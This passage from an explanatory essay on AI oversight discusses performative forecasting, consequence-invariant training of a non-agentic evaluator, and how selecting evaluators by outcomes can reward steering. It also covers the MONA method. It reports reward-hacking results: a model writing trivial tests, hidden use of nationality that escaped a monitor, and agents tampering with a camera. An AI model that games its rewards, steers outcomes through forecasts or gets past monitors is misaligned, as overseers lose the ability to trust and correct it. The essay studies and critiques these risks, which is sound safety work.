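|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score, so a model trained to minimise this error on live forecasts would learn to announce 0 or 100 per cent, because an extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. It would learn to influence customers even though nobody cared whether the lamp sold out.

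*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this problem affects every *strictly proper scoring rule*. Under these rules, which include squared error, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For each rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast does not come true, even when exactly one forecast would.

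More encouragingly, repeated retraining led to honest forecasts, or came close, in the same paper's settings. Each round fits the model to the latest results as if the forecast had not influenced them, so a forecast never gets credit for an outcome it helped to cause. Suppose the shop retrains its model this way each week. A forecast of 100 per cent leads to a real chance of 90 per cent, so the next model forecasts 90. That leads to 82, then to about 76, and the forecasts approach 50.

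A model "trained only for accuracy" is therefore safe from this incentive only if its training treats the facts as fixed.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues' predictor learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each statement after seeing that data. They require *consequence-invariant training*, which forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what follows from releasing its answers. The rule covers real, predicted and desired consequences, and it also applies when developers choose among saved versions of the model.

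This applies to good consequences too, so the company must not reward the predictor for preventing outages. It may train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of releasing a forecast. If the shop later records what happened, the company can add those observations to the dataset for a new training run.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if it were made. If customers rushed to buy the lamp only when the forecast was above 50 per cent, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent might both be accurate. The choice between them affects the world. Bengio and colleagues assign it to the program around the predictor, which has to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as choosing the forecast with less predicted harm. If no forecast would come true, the program can choose the one that would come closest.

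Formally, the requirement is a symmetry condition. If two futures were equally likely given the past, training must treat a predictor the same way after the two futures are swapped throughout its questions. A training process that favoured predictors for bringing about one of the two futures would fail this test.

The paper illustrates the idea with a *random walk*, in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. If the predictor releases a forecast between 25 and 75 per cent that the marker will move right, that forecast becomes the marker's actual chance of moving right. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so the predictor can steer the marker without losing accuracy. To bring the marker to position 10, it could forecast 75 per cent whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right.

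In this setting, left and right are mirror images. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

chance of moving right at *z* = 1 − chance of moving right at −*z*.

A predictor that steered towards 10 would break this rule. It would forecast 75 per cent at position 5, so the rule would require it to forecast 25 per cent at −5, which would push the marker away from 10.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. It does not cover a target in the centre, because a predictor that pushes left from every positive position and right from every negative one satisfies the equation and steers the marker to 0. It also depends on how many symmetries there are and whether the predictor's questions can express the exchanged events, which the paper does not analyse. That could be a serious gap for the web shop, because an equally likely counterpart of "the shop goes offline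 on Friday" might be a collection of unrelated events that no ordinary sentence describes.

The requirement also applies to the training process, not to every predictor it produces. The ideal predictor has the symmetry, but a partly trained one can make asymmetric errors by accident.

### Small errors that add up to steering

Suppose the evaluator's estimates are 1 unit too low for commands that use software from supplier A and 1 unit too high for commands that use supplier B's. An auditor examining a single verdict would probably accept an error of that size. But over a year, more commands involving A get through, and the shop ends up depending on A for everything. The evaluator has the same problem as the agent it checks, because its individually acceptable verdicts have led to a result the company would have refused.

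Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful patterns of this kind are rare among possible predictors and that training does not reward them. They call a predictor *dangerous* if running it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub>, the limit for the whole deployment. To compare like with like, they sort predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Their main theorem states that at every stage of training,

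probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. For example, if *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

The paper's example of rarity is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, a total of 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of predictors made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

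The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the illustrative figure depends almost entirely on that assumption. If a single blind spot, found in 1 per cent of predictors, caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1 per cent. Software updates with a shared flaw also fail together. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training score.

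The theorem takes only simple arithmetic to apply once *C* and *R* are known, but nobody can calculate either directly. If training does not reward consequences, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors, which supports a small *C*. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some property that it does reward. The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting assumptions to produce harmful predictions. Testers could disprove a claim that *R* is tiny by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim.

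The safety argument does not cover misuse, agents built on the predictor, or deployments in which several predictors interact. It also does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An evaluator with no goals could still underestimate the harm each time an agent deletes a log file, and those errors would add up.

The most serious honest mistake may be to overlook a possible explanation. Bengio warned in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even a cautious evaluator could be confidently wrong about harm if it missed a correct hypothesis. Sampling more hypotheses from the same model might never turn up the missing one. Bengio suggested making sure that the model at least considers the theories people have already written down.

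*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* critiques this weakness in the 2024 paper that included the slot-machine experiment. The 2024 paper's bound on harm holds only if the true theory is among those the predictor considers. According to the critique, checking this condition in an open-ended setting means checking that the predictor understands the world well enough, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

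The 2026 paper also assumes that the candidate models include a correct one, and it measures safety against the ideal predictor's beliefs rather than the truth. The company could test its predictor on past incidents, but good results would not show that the candidates include a correct model. These limits weaken the claim that the predictor can foresee cumulative harm, but they don't imply that it has a goal.

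### Choosing an evaluator by its results

The company might breach consequence-invariant training through ordinary good management. Suppose it has ten versions of its predictor, all equally accurate on past records. It tries each on the live servers for a month and keeps the one with the fewest incidents. That version might be better at recognising dangerous commands, or it might overestimate the risk of sending managers information that would lead them to relax the limit.

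Choosing the best of ten candidates can multiply the share of a given type of predictor by up to ten. A type that makes up one in 1,000 candidates could make up one in 100 winners. If the company repeated this every month, each time starting with new variations on the last winner, twelve rounds could multiply the share by up to 10¹², enough to offset a starting share of one in a trillion.

Training on the outcomes of whole trajectories carries the same danger when the evaluator influenced those outcomes. VANGUARD, the evaluator that learned from finished tasks, trained on simulated records whose endings it could not change, so rewarding it for matching labels based on those records did not reward it for steering the tasks. Rewarding an evaluator for low total harm during the months it supervised would reward steering, even if its only output was a forecast.

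The company can compare versions on stored records and add new incidents to the next dataset. But the rule would be hard to follow perfectly, because managers would surely replace an evaluator that had allowed a disaster, and that would be selecting evaluators by their consequences. One such decision applies much less selection pressure than a monthly contest, but it still falls outside the conditions the paper's argument assumes.

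### Memory and budgets

The Scientist AI predictor has no memory, which makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan over many verdicts. The record it receives with each question could weaken this protection, depending on what the record contains.

A record of commands and results is not a goal. The risk increases if the record includes the predictor's notes and earlier estimates, because the predictor may then base new verdicts on earlier mistaken ones. It could also use these notes to coordinate its errors, even without internal memory. Ordinary software could keep the record instead and leave out the predictor's comments. The company would then have to do without the summaries that make a long record manageable, or get them from another model.

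A simple harm budget does not require a preference about the future either, since the evaluator only checks how much is left. The difficulty arises when the evaluator tries to ration the budget. On the 2nd of the month, it might refuse a harmless-looking restart because the agent may need the units for a security patch on the 28th. An evaluator that chooses its verdicts to get the most useful work out of the whole month has a month-long objective, much like the minimiser.

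The company could avoid this by writing the reservation into the rule, for example by keeping 10 of the 50 units for security patches. The evaluator would then apply a limit that people chose and would not have to plan. The rule would sometimes reserve too much or too little, but the company could see why.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also points out that a predictor may have no goals when it leaves training, but anyone can build a program around it that pursues one. The critique calls preventing this a matter of governance, because no theorem about training can guarantee that such a program won't be built. Every working evaluator needs a surrounding program to store the record, apply the limit and manage the budget, so the company has to examine that program as well as the predictor.

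### Using the verdict as a veto or as a reward

The gatekeeper's veto stops a command but does not retrain the agent. Developers could also use the evaluator's estimates as a training signal, giving the agent points for useful work and subtracting points for predicted harm. If they train the agent to maximise its total over a month,

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,

they give it a month-long objective. An action on the 2nd can now pay off because it improves the score on the 28th. It might do so by preventing an outage, or by making the evaluator's later estimates too low. The designers would have kept long-horizon goals out of the evaluator and then used its forecasts to create one in the agent.

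Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that training against a monitor can make bad behaviour harder to detect, because an agent may learn to get past the monitor instead of behaving well. It can also be hard to keep vetoes out of the training signal. If developers later train the agent on its sessions with the fewest vetoes, the vetoes become part of its reward.

### Far-sighted approval of single steps

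MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a way to train an agent with far-sighted feedback but no trajectory-long objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and all later ones:

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ.

With MONA, it gets credit only for the current step:

*r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may look far ahead but must give this judgment without waiting for the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this setup removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer at a later one.

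The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. This resembles harm by combination, since no single step is enough. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

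In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mention of it. The model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

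The monitor itself made little difference in the loan task. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were broadly the same.

The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera is meant to end the task after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to interfere with the camera and score twice, but an agent trained with MONA did not. When the approval was noisy, agents that planned only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, an agent with an intermediate planning horizon could do the task without tampering.

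The result most relevant to forecasting came from the loan task, when the researchers tried a different kind of approval. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the resulting score as the approval. The model in training again made hidden use of nationality, even though it still optimised only one step. The overseer was now rewarding whatever led to a high score, and the score was flawed.

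A perfect forecast of that score would probably have had the same effect. A designer who uses a long-range predictor as the overseer therefore needs it to predict the harm that matters, not the score the agent will eventually receive.

An agent trained with MONA will not learn strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before they understood its value. MONA also does not stop an agent from cheating in a single step. It removes only the incentive that training creates, so an agent may still pursue a long-term strategy that it learned in some other way. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

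MONA also does not limit total harm. The agent may still restart the servers forty times if the overseer considers each restart useful enough to approve. To prevent this, the company would need to have the overseer consider the running total before each approval, or set a separate limit on the total.

The experiments with exact approval also assume an overseer that few companies could have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with simple models that learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering. The table compares the best run with calibrated learned approval with results that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

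| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with the camera | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Learned approval prevented tampering in this run, but the agent rarely did its job. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to misbehave, as with the agents that received reversed forecasts. Longer training might produce an agent that is both useful and safe, or one that learns to tamper.
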